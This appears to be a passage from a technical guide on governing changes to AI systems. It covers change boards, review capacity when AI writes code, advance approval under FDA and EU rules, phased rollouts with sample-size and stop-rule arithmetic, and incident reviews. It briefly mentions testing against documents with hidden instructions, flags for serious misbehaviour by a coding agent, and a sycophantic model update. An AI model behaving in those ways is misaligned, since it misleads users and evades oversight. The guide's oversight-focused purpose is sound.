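Britain's Financial Conduct Authority analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. It found that 1.6% of all changes, and 3.8% of those the firms classed as major, had caused an incident. Change boards were one of the main controls on major changes, yet they approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

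A board that approves nearly everything may still be useful. Teams may prepare better because they know a board will review their changes, and major changes might have failed even more often without one. But a board that never rejects a change probably checks little, and the FCA suggests that many work more like "flight control", deciding when changes go in. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused new incidents, despite hurried checks, which also makes the full process look less valuable. That figure may be too low, though, because staff fixing an open incident may not record a new one when the fix goes wrong.

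These two sources provide fairly good evidence that outside approval slows teams down. Their evidence that it doesn't reduce faults is weaker, and neither provides much evidence about harm that builds up slowly from bad advice.

### Why large releases are harder to repair

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a week and each has a 2% chance of being faulty. If the team releases four changes every weekday, the chance that a release contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%. If it releases all 20 once a week, the chance is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

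| | Four changes every weekday | 20 changes once a week |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a release contains a fault | 7.8% | 33% |
| Expected faults per week | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Suspects when a release goes wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Pairs of changes that might interact badly | 6 | 190 |
| Good changes lost if the team undoes a release with one fault | 3 | 19 |

Users get the same number of faults either way, but the team with weekly releases has more trouble finding and undoing them. Pairs of changes matter particularly for AI systems. For example, the appliance shop's assistant gave away £50 refunds because of a prompt edit and a new tool that were each harmless alone.

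The change fail rate is also misleading in this example because it measures the share of releases that fail, not the number of faults. It makes the weekly team look four times worse than the daily team, although their users see equally many faults. If a board caught half of all faults but forced the team to release weekly, the change fail rate would be 18%, compared with the daily team's 7.8%. The board would appear to have made things worse, although users saw half as many faults. It would have to catch 80% of faults to match the daily team's rate. Some of the link that DORA found between slow approval, large releases and failure may therefore result from how the rate is calculated.

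The argument about repair still holds. In the FCA's figures, firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better on a combined measure that included the severity and length of incidents. But small releases help only if the team notices a fault quickly. If a customer discovers in May that the assistant gave bad advice in March, a team making 20 changes a week has made about 160 more since.

### What boards can still do

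DORA would use peer review and automated tests to approve individual changes, but would keep the board to coordinate teams, improve the process and advise on business decisions that need senior approval.

Boards are useful for coordinating changes. The insurer's board noticed that new policy wording was due a day after the model swap, which a colleague on the assistant's team could easily have missed. However, a board can do this without approving every change, because it needs only a shared calendar and the power to move dates.

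Suppliers' changes don't reach the board as requests. The FCA found that most firms in its review did not track these changes, although they caused 22% of the third-party incidents that firms reported. A board could assign someone to follow the AI supplier's announcements.

Boards also produce evidence for auditors. A colleague's recorded approval can satisfy segregation of duties, but it doesn't show that anyone with enough authority accepted the remaining risk. The insurer had to decide whether a 30% saving justified about 900 wrong answers a day. An engineer can measure both figures but shouldn't make that decision alone, because Marta Duarte's claims staff will deal with the consequences.

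The FCA's review also gives some support to formal governance. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements, perhaps because people had learned how to use them. DORA found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. An organisation that keeps its board can at least publish what the board needs and how long a decision takes.

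### Review when AI writes the changes

Replacing boards with peer review works only if colleagues have time to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where finding that time became difficult. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

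The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI coding tools and when. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as the target. But developers chose when to start, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the adopters' enthusiasm.

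Average output rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month per active developer. The main estimate from He et al., which is more cautious, is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

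For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Human reviewers commented on about 65 of those 310, compared with 39 of the original 100, so they did more work in total. But about 99 of the 310 received no human review, compared with 11 of the original 100.

He and colleagues found no sign in two measures that many more faults were getting through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

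Perhaps the automated reviewers were good substitutes, or the missing human reviews had never caught much. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment both before and after. Developers may also have stopped reversing bad changes because AI made it easy to write another fix on top. Bug fixes per developer did grow faster than pull requests overall, to 2.6 times their earlier level compared with 1.8 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

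They also point out that their measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that the company was unusually well prepared for AI. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that a company can do without human review.

The same growth would strain a change board even more. If a team went from 20 changes a week to 62, and the board spent eight minutes on each, as in the example in *Phase 8*, the meeting would take more than eight hours.

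### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

One response is to have senior engineers approve anything AI helped write. News reports said that Amazon introduced such a rule in March 2026, after several outages, but Amazon denies it.

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Employees quoted in Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* said that AI tools had been involved in two outages, that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. Amazon acknowledged only the Cost Explorer outage, which affected one of its 39 cloud regions. It blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with none. Even so, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

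In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document for a meeting on the outages had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. It also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop.

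The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, also following the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and, in a public statement, called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

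Both sides could be partly right, since Amazon could have slowed changes to critical systems without making a special rule for AI. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the internal documents.

The reported rule would take up a lot of senior engineers' time at any company that adopted it. Twelve junior engineers working at the rate He and colleagues measured would produce about 530 pull requests a month. If three senior engineers shared the reviews, each would have to review about eight every working day on top of their own work, and they would probably start approving some without reading them properly.

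It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered the wiki incident, because the AI tool gave advice and wrote no code. A senior engineer who saw the change might have recognised that the advice was out of date, which is a fair argument for senior review. But in its statement, Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Limiting how much a single action can affect would help whether a person or an AI made the mistake, and wouldn't require a senior engineer to read every change.

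### Approving a type of change in advance

If reviewers can't read every change, an organisation can approve more types of change in advance, as with ITIL's standard changes. With AI systems, the hard part is defining each type narrowly enough that the approval still makes sense for the hundredth change made under it.

The insurer could approve updates to the telephone numbers and opening hours in its assistant's documents in advance. The release software would check that each update changes nothing else, that the new numbers match the company directory and that the assistant still answers 200 test questions correctly. A colleague would confirm each update, and the advance approval would lapse after six months unless the board renewed it.

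Automated checks can also set limits on changes that colleagues have already approved. DORA gives the example of blocking any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold.

Small changes can add up even when each one is classified correctly. Suppose the insurer approves in advance any prompt edit that raises the rate of wrong answers about cover by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten permitted edits could raise the new model's rate from 0.9% to 1.9%. The insurer should compare every edit with the version it had on the day of the approval, not with the previous edit. It would also need a bigger test, because 0.1 points is only three conversations in 3,000, which could easily be chance.

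Letting authors repeat a failed test also gives a faulty change more chances to pass by luck. Authors may have good reason to rerun a test, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. But if a faulty change has a 20% chance of passing each run, an author who can try five times has a 67% chance of getting it through. The release software should therefore record every attempt and evaluate the results together.

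### Sending only risky changes to people

Risk-scoring software estimates how likely each change is to cause trouble, and people review those with high scores, so nobody has to define a safe type of change.

Meta has developed a "diff risk score" to identify code changes likely to cause severe faults. A diff is the set of lines that a change adds, removes or alters. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on past diffs that had caused severe faults for users. Meta can hold back new diffs that score above a threshold. In three comparisons, language models adapted for the task caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many severe faults as the simpler statistical model in production.

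That is a worthwhile improvement in two of the three comparisons, but readers can't tell from a ratio how many faults still get through. Catching 1.5 times as many could mean catching 15% of faults instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 60%.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) is a case study at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, which stops all changes during live events even though only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents. In a test on 2024 data, the paper's scoring model flagged 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky.

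Suppose the team wants to make 1,000 changes during a live event, and 50 of them are risky. At those rates, the model would send about 43 changes to people for review, including 39 of the risky ones. The other 957 would go ahead without human review, and 11 of those would be risky. This assumes risky changes were as rare in the test data as they are in practice. If they were more common in the test data, a larger share of the changes sent to people would be false alarms.

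A complete freeze stops all 50 risky changes, but the model would let 11 through while customers were watching. The paper's claim that the model reduces the freeze "without compromising safety" is therefore too generous. Using the model may still be worthwhile, because the freeze also holds up 950 harmless changes. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during live events, and planned to start by running it without letting it affect decisions.

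Risk scores would probably work less well for changes to an AI assistant. Both companies trained their models on recorded faults or incidents, so the training data left out harm that nobody noticed. The scores also depend largely on the text of a change. The instruction "keep answers short" adds only three words to a prompt, and a model trained on ordinary code is unlikely to predict that it could make the assistant leave out a warning about a deep fryer.

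### Advance approval in American and European law

Makers of medical devices have a stronger reason to get changes approved in advance, since they may otherwise have to submit a new application to a regulator. In the United States, they can include a predetermined change control plan in their first application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They can then make the authorised changes without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a version from December 2024.

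Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects.

A hypothetical company's software looks for bleeding in brain scans. The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from them. Each new version must find at least 95% of the bleeds in 2,000 scans that the company kept out of training, and at least 93% on every older type of scanner. The older scanners need their own limit because software that gets better at reading new images may get worse at reading old ones, as the assessment of effects explains. The company can release any version that meets these limits to hospitals, but the plan doesn't cover a version that misses one.

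This is stricter than most standard changes because the regulator sees the test before the company knows the results. But the company still runs the test itself, and the FDA doesn't approve each new version. After a few years, the 2,000 scans may also no longer resemble those of the patients hospitals treat. And the plan doesn't cover changes the company didn't foresee, such as replacing a component that its supplier has withdrawn.

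The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include software that scores loan applications. Before releasing such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, in some cases with an outside body, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of "substantial modification" also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, so replacing a fixed model as planned may not require a new assessment.

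Providers don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain other EU laws, such as medical devices. The postponed sections include the provider's duty to carry out the assessment, but not Article 43 itself.

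The same regulation clarifies that systems already on the market when the duties begin remain exempt as long as their design stays the same. A significant design change makes all the duties apply. A bank whose loan-scoring system dates from before December 2027 will therefore have a reason to keep the old model even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes, or to describe a large change as a small one.

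## Phased rollout: stages, sample sizes and stop rules

The insurer's reviewers tested the new model on 3,000 past conversations, 600 flood questions and 400 documents with hidden instructions. Once live, it will handle about 4,000 conversations an hour, as many as the reviewers' test cases combined. A fault that affects one conversation in 2,000 might turn up a couple of times in the tests, or not at all, but it would affect about 50 customers a day.

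A phased rollout gives the insurer a chance to find such a fault while most customers still have the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends releasing models and prompts this way for the usual reason, that tests before release can't fully predict what happens afterwards. It cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title includes "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

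### From shadow running to full release

Shadow running works like Duke Health's silent evaluation. The new version answers copies of customers' requests, but customers don't see its replies. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends shadow running for any change to a model or to the hardware and software that run it, because a fixed set of test questions doesn't reproduce the volume and varying length of live requests.

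Airbnb used shadow running when it replaced its customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month in 11 languages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company sent real requests through both systems and compared about 1,000 of the replies in detail. The old system invented options for the customer, such as a cancellation or refund step, in about 2% of cases. The new one delivered no invented options, but it repeated itself more and had a worse tone.

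Airbnb had set its launch requirements, including at most 1% bad responses and at least 90% correct ones. Human reviewers read 1,173 of the new system's conversations. One development version met the standards for correctness and sticking to its sources but failed an internal risk check, so Airbnb didn't extend it to more users.

Shadow running can't show how customers react to the new assistant. If the insurer's new assistant asks which room flooded, nobody answers, because the customer is talking to the old one. From the second exchange onwards, the new assistant is continuing a conversation in which the old one gave the earlier replies. The insurer also has to disconnect the shadow version from the tool that opens claims, or some customers will end up with two claims.

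Internal use often comes next. Claims staff make good testers because they know what the policies cover, but they don't ask questions the way a customer with water damage does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

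At the canary stage, customers see the new version's answers for the first time. The insurer might give the new model to 1% of its customers, who should be picked at random, and compare them with customers who still have the old one. If it starts with users of its mobile app, who may be younger and have simpler policies, it won't know whether a difference comes from the model or from the customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) notes that a canary can't repair an invalid comparison. Each customer should also stay with one model, so that a claim that takes three conversations doesn't switch models partway through.

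If the canary stage goes well, the insurer raises the share in steps, perhaps to 10%, 50% and 100%, and someone decides at each step whether to continue. Airbnb expanded region by region and language by language and kept the old system ready to take over.

### Staging by trust and by authority

Instead of expanding a rollout by random shares of users, an organisation can start with the people it trusts most, or give everyone access but limit what the system may do without a person's approval.

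Staging by trust suits a model whose main danger is misuse. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, smallest first, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 was much faster. On Thursday 3 September, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got access first so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities. A day later, the model began to reach Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex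 with GPT-6 Astra*). Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan followed within days, but could use Astra only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, not in ordinary chat (Digital Trends, *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*). People on the Free and Go plans had no access at that point (Engadget, *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*).

OpenAI also phased in what people could do with the model. At launch, Astra would help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

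The limits on hacking probably did more for safety than the order in which customers got access. A company that received Astra on Thursday might have found a flaw in its software by Friday, but it could hardly have fixed it and sent the fix to all its users. One day is also too short to learn much about rare misbehaviour. Even so, paying customers complained about the wait. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that Altman apologised and OpenAI reset these customers' usage limits as compensation. A developer that expects such complaints has a reason to keep its stages short.

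Trusted users are also unrepresentative of other users. A security team that looks for flaws may find Astra very reliable, but that is little evidence of how the model behaves with a student who asks it to tidy up a folder of photographs.

Staging by authority limits the damage each mistake can do. The insurer's assistant could begin by drafting replies that staff approve, then answer customers directly, then open claims after the customer confirms the details, and finally open them by itself. If staff correct 3 in 1,000 drafts in the drafting stage, the insurer has a rough idea of how many errors customers would have seen. But staff who approve drafts without reading them will also correct few, and the assistant will look more reliable than it is.

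Few organisations have published evidence about the last steps. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and only two could make changes. Both worked within tight restrictions. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison on a live service, which the survey treats as the only kind of evidence that can show whether outcomes improve.

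### How many conversations a comparison needs

Most of the assistant's wrong answers do little damage, because the customer asks again or a member of staff corrects them. Harmful advice, such as telling a customer to throw away damaged furniture before an assessor has seen it, is rarer. Suppose the old model gives harmful advice in 1 conversation in 2,000 and the new model gives it in 1 in 1,000. The figures that follow ignore the flood questions that stay with the old model.

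The insurer wants a test that would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if the two models were equally harmful (5% significance), and that would detect a real doubling 80% of the time (80% power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the standard formula for the number of conversations with each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.0005 and 0.001, n is about 47,000. In samples of that size, the insurer would expect about 24 cases of harmful advice from the old model and 47 from the new one. With smaller samples, both counts would be lower, and chance could more easily explain the difference between them.

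The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, so a 1% stage would need 47 days to reach 47,000 conversations and a 10% stage would need just under five days. The insurer can save some time by comparing the new model with everyone who still has the old one, instead of with a group of equal size. The 1% stage then needs only about 32,000 conversations, which would still take about a month.

Large faults show up much sooner. If the new model gave harmful advice in 1 conversation in 20, the insurer would need only about 150 conversations to notice, which would take four hours at 1%. A sensible plan is therefore to spend a day or two at 1% looking for large faults, then move to 10% to look for subtler ones.

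*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a prompt change to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while monitoring speed, error rates and user feedback. For the insurer, that means 5,000 to 20,000 conversations. This is plenty to detect a prompt that makes one in ten replies fail, but the chance of detecting the doubling in harmful advice is only about 15% when comparing two groups of 5,000 conversations and 45% with two groups of 20,000.

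All this assumes that the insurer can tell which conversations contain harmful advice. Staff can't read 94,000 transcripts in five days, so the insurer will probably use software to flag them. When harm is rare, even a small error rate in the flagging can greatly increase the sample needed. If the software catches every harmful conversation but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the insurer is comparing a rate of 1.05% with one of 1.10%, and it needs about 680,000 conversations with each model instead of 47,000. Staff can avoid needing the larger sample by reading only the flagged conversations, about 500 for each model.

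The marking software may also flag fewer of the new model's mistakes if that model writes more confidently. Lonkar recommends checking the automatic marks against a trusted procedure, such as human judgement, on a fresh sample for each new version, because an update can change the style of the answers and with it the accuracy of the marks. At the insurer, staff would also have to read some conversations that the software had passed.

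### How much harm staging prevents

A 1% stage prevents less than 99% of the harm from a bad release, because the insurer collects evidence more slowly when fewer customers have the new model, and so takes longer to find the fault.

The extra harm during the test is the same whatever share of conversations goes to the new model. Let N be the number of conversations a day, f the share that go to the new model, and d the added rate of harm, here 0.0005. The new model handles f·N conversations a day, so the insurer needs n/(f·N) days to collect the n conversations for its test. The new model causes f·N·d extra cases of harmful advice a day, so the total over the test is n/(f·N) × f·N·d = n·d, or about 24 cases.

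The harm doesn't end when the test gives its result. Someone has to see the result, rule out a mistake in the data, persuade the person in charge and switch customers back. If this takes L days, the extra harm in that time is f·N·d·L. The total is

expected extra harm = n·d + f·N·d·L

Suppose L is four days, because the result arrives on a Thursday afternoon and Marta Duarte decides on Monday.

| Share with the new model | Days to collect 47,000 conversations | Extra harm during the test | Extra harm while people decide | Total |
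|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 24 | 100 | 124 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 24 | 200 | 224 |

Nearly all the benefit of staging in this example comes from reducing the last part of the formula, the harm that happens while people notice the problem and decide what to do about it. An organisation can also reduce this harm by deciding faster. If software switched customers back within an hour of the result, the extra harm at full release would fall from about 224 cases to about 26, the same as at the 1% stage.

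However, the bottom row of the table is too optimistic, because at full release nobody has the old model and the insurer has nothing to compare the new one with. It could use last month's figures, but harmful advice may have risen because of a storm or because thousands of policies came up for renewal. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises a related problem. When a company retrains a model because its traffic is changing, the traffic keeps changing during the comparison, and the change may also have corrupted the data behind the new version. Comparing two models in the same week at least exposes both to the same conditions.

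The insurer can keep a comparison group by leaving 5% of customers on the old model for a few weeks after the main release. With that group it could still detect the doubling in about three and a half days. It has to end the arrangement by 30 June, when the supplier withdraws the old model.

Slow stages also delay the benefits of a good change. The board expected the model swap to prevent about 500 wrong answers about cover a day. On that estimate, holding it at 1% for 47 days would let through about 23,000 wrong answers that a full rollout would have prevented, whereas holding it at 10% for five days would let through about 2,000. The slower plan would prevent about 18 cases of harmful advice, but only if the new model has the fault. The faster plan looks better unless the harm is very serious. Duarte has to weigh large losses for a few customers against small losses for thousands.

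### Stop rules and repeated checks

A stop rule is a condition, fixed before release, that halts or reverses the rollout when the results meet it. The insurer might adopt four:

- If the assistant shows a customer somebody else's policy, even once, software returns everyone to the old model.
- If the share of conversations that fail or time out doubles for 15 minutes, software does the same.
- If harmful advice is significantly more common with the new model, the release manager freezes the rollout at its current share and Duarte decides within a day.
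- If staff fall behind with marking the conversations, the share stays where it is.

The last rule stops the insurer from treating missing data as good news. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers such as alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns in the agent's tool use.

If the rule on harmful advice uses an ordinary significance test, the false alarm rate is 5% only if the insurer runs the test once, at a time chosen in advance. If the release manager checks the results every morning and stops the rollout the first time they appear significant, each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the false alarm rate is about 14%.

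Checking the results more often produces many more false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) ran 100 simulations at Netflix in which the old and new versions were identical. They applied two common tests after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. At a 5% level, each test should have raised about five false alarms, but one raised 64 and the other 57. Netflix's developers did check repeatedly in this way, because they wanted to catch faults early.

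A sequential test avoids this problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5% however often people check. In the same simulations, it raised none. Lindon and colleagues draw a band of uncertainty around the results for each version and stop the rollout when the bands no longer overlap. Because a test of two equally good versions could otherwise run forever, developers can also set a tolerance, and the test ends once it shows that any difference is smaller than that.

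The drawback of the sequential band is that it is wider. With 10,000 measurements, an ordinary 95% band extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of the measured distribution, and the sequential band extends about 2.8. The sequential band needs roughly four times as much data to be as narrow as the ordinary one.

Netflix can do this because its measurements arrive quickly. In one case, a new version of its app made programmes slower to start, and the test detected the fault in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped programmes from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's existing method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The test also compares the whole range of delays, because a new version can lengthen the longest delays without changing the average.

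A simpler method would suit the insurer better, because its harmful conversations are far rarer and staff need time to read them. It could plan five checks and require significance at the 1% level at each, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. To keep 80% power, the last check would need about 70,000 conversations with each model, which would take seven days at the 10% stage.

The insurer should also ask whether a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are the right choices. Both are conventions from scientific research, where false discoveries are a particular concern. In a rollout, a false alarm delays the release by a few days, while a missed fault reaches every customer. A test with 80% power misses one in five faults of the size it is designed to detect. If the insurer tested only for an increase in harm and accepted false alarms in 20% of harmless releases, it could detect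 the doubling 95% of the time with a single check of about 37,000 conversations.

### Software that stops a rollout

Large companies have many rollouts in progress at once, so when something breaks, they first have to work out which one to stop. Microsoft built Gandalf to do this for its cloud service, Azure. The system matches each fault signal to the rollouts under way at that place and time, ranks the likely causes, and decides whether the damage is serious enough to stop a rollout (Li et al., 2020). It handles more than 20 terabytes of data a day, according to a summary of the paper on Adrian Colyer's blog. Azure used Gandalf alongside pre-release tests and local monitors, because a change to one service can break another that depends on it.

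After more than 18 months in use, Gandalf had 92.4% precision and 100% recall for rollouts to the data plane, which carries customers' work. About 8 of every 100 alarms for these rollouts were false, and no bad data plane rollout caused a high-impact outage in Azure's computing service. For rollouts to the control plane, which manages the service, precision was 94.9% and recall was 99.8%.

These results are excellent, but they come from 2020 and concern faults that computers can detect, such as failed requests. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that canaries and automatic rollback need a meaningful signal of quality, which AI models in use often lack. It proposed predicting a model's accuracy from unlabeled traffic and tracking business results such as customer satisfaction. Uber now monitors the distribution of its models'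 predictions as well as their speed and availability, and can block a new model in high-risk cases until someone resolves the problem. That works well for a model that predicts a number, such as an arrival time, but it is harder to define what distribution of outputs is normal for a model that gives advice about leaking roofs.

Few measurements of staged releases for language-model services have been published, and Airbnb's are among the most detailed. By the last day of its 5% stage, 1,346 users had the new assistant and 1,328 had the old one. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, a difference far too large to be chance. The new assistant might have been keeping users from reaching a person, so Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb also checked how often users reached one. That rate barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

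The 5% stage was too small to show whether more users solved their problems without staff. The estimated gain was 5.1 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. A later, larger stage gave a smaller but much more certain estimate. A harm that affected 1 user in 1,000 would probably have appeared only once or twice in the 5% stage, if at all, and nobody could have distinguished it from chance.

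### What the stages miss

Rare harms can get through every stage. If the insurer sees no case of a particular harm in 47,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 16,000. At full release, that could still mean six cases a day.

A five-day stage can't reveal harms that appear late or build up with use, however many customers take part. Bad advice may come to light only when a claim fails months later, and customers may gradually stop reading their policies because the assistant always has an answer.

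A stage also can't reveal a harm that nobody measures. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were sycophantic, so more users would not have helped.

Early users may differ from later ones even when the insurer picks them at random. A random 10% of customers in a dry week will ask few questions about storm damage. Some problems also depend on the size of the release. If the new assistant sends an extra 1% of customers to the phone line, the 10% stage adds 100 calls a day, which staff can handle, but full release adds 1,000, and customers with urgent claims may not get through.

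Anthropic had several of these problems at once in 2025. It normally tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check them, and releases them first to small canary groups. Even so, three faults in the systems that run its Claude models reduced the quality of answers in August and September, as its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.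 Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished releasing the fix on every platform on 18 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It reversed the change on 2 September. Around the same time, new code for choosing each next word exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. Anthropic reversed that change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. After users' reports suggested that the bug also affected Claude Opus 3, it reversed the change for that model on 12 September.

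The 0.8% figure helps explain why the routing fault lasted a month. When a fault affects only 0.8% of requests, its effect on the average is 125 times smaller than its effect on those requests. Detecting an effect 125 times smaller takes 125 squared times as large a sample, so a test of the average would need roughly 16,000 times as many requests as a test of the affected requests alone. Anthropic couldn't run the smaller test until it knew which requests were affected.

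The canary groups also couldn't warn Anthropic about what happened on 29 August. A fault that was small during the early stages became serious because of a separate change that didn't touch the model. When complaints rose that day, staff didn't immediately connect them with that change, which looked like routine work on traffic.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the number of complaints was growing.

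Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use, instead of relying on checks around a release. It also asked users to keep reporting problems. The insurer could make such reports more useful by recording which model, prompt and server produced each answer. Staff could then sort complaints by version and look for clusters, including any that start weeks after the last stage ends.

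## Changes that skip the approvals or the stages

Approvals and stages protect customers only from changes that go through them. Most of the organisations in this section had a careful process for their main releases, but the harmful change didn't go through it. Sometimes nobody broke a rule, because the rules didn't cover that kind of change.

### Updates that nobody counted as releases

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. Before July 2024 it updated the sensor in two ways. It tested new versions, which include the sensor's machine-learning models, both manually and automatically, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent files of detection rules to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's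 *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, they did not get the same tests and reviews as software updates.

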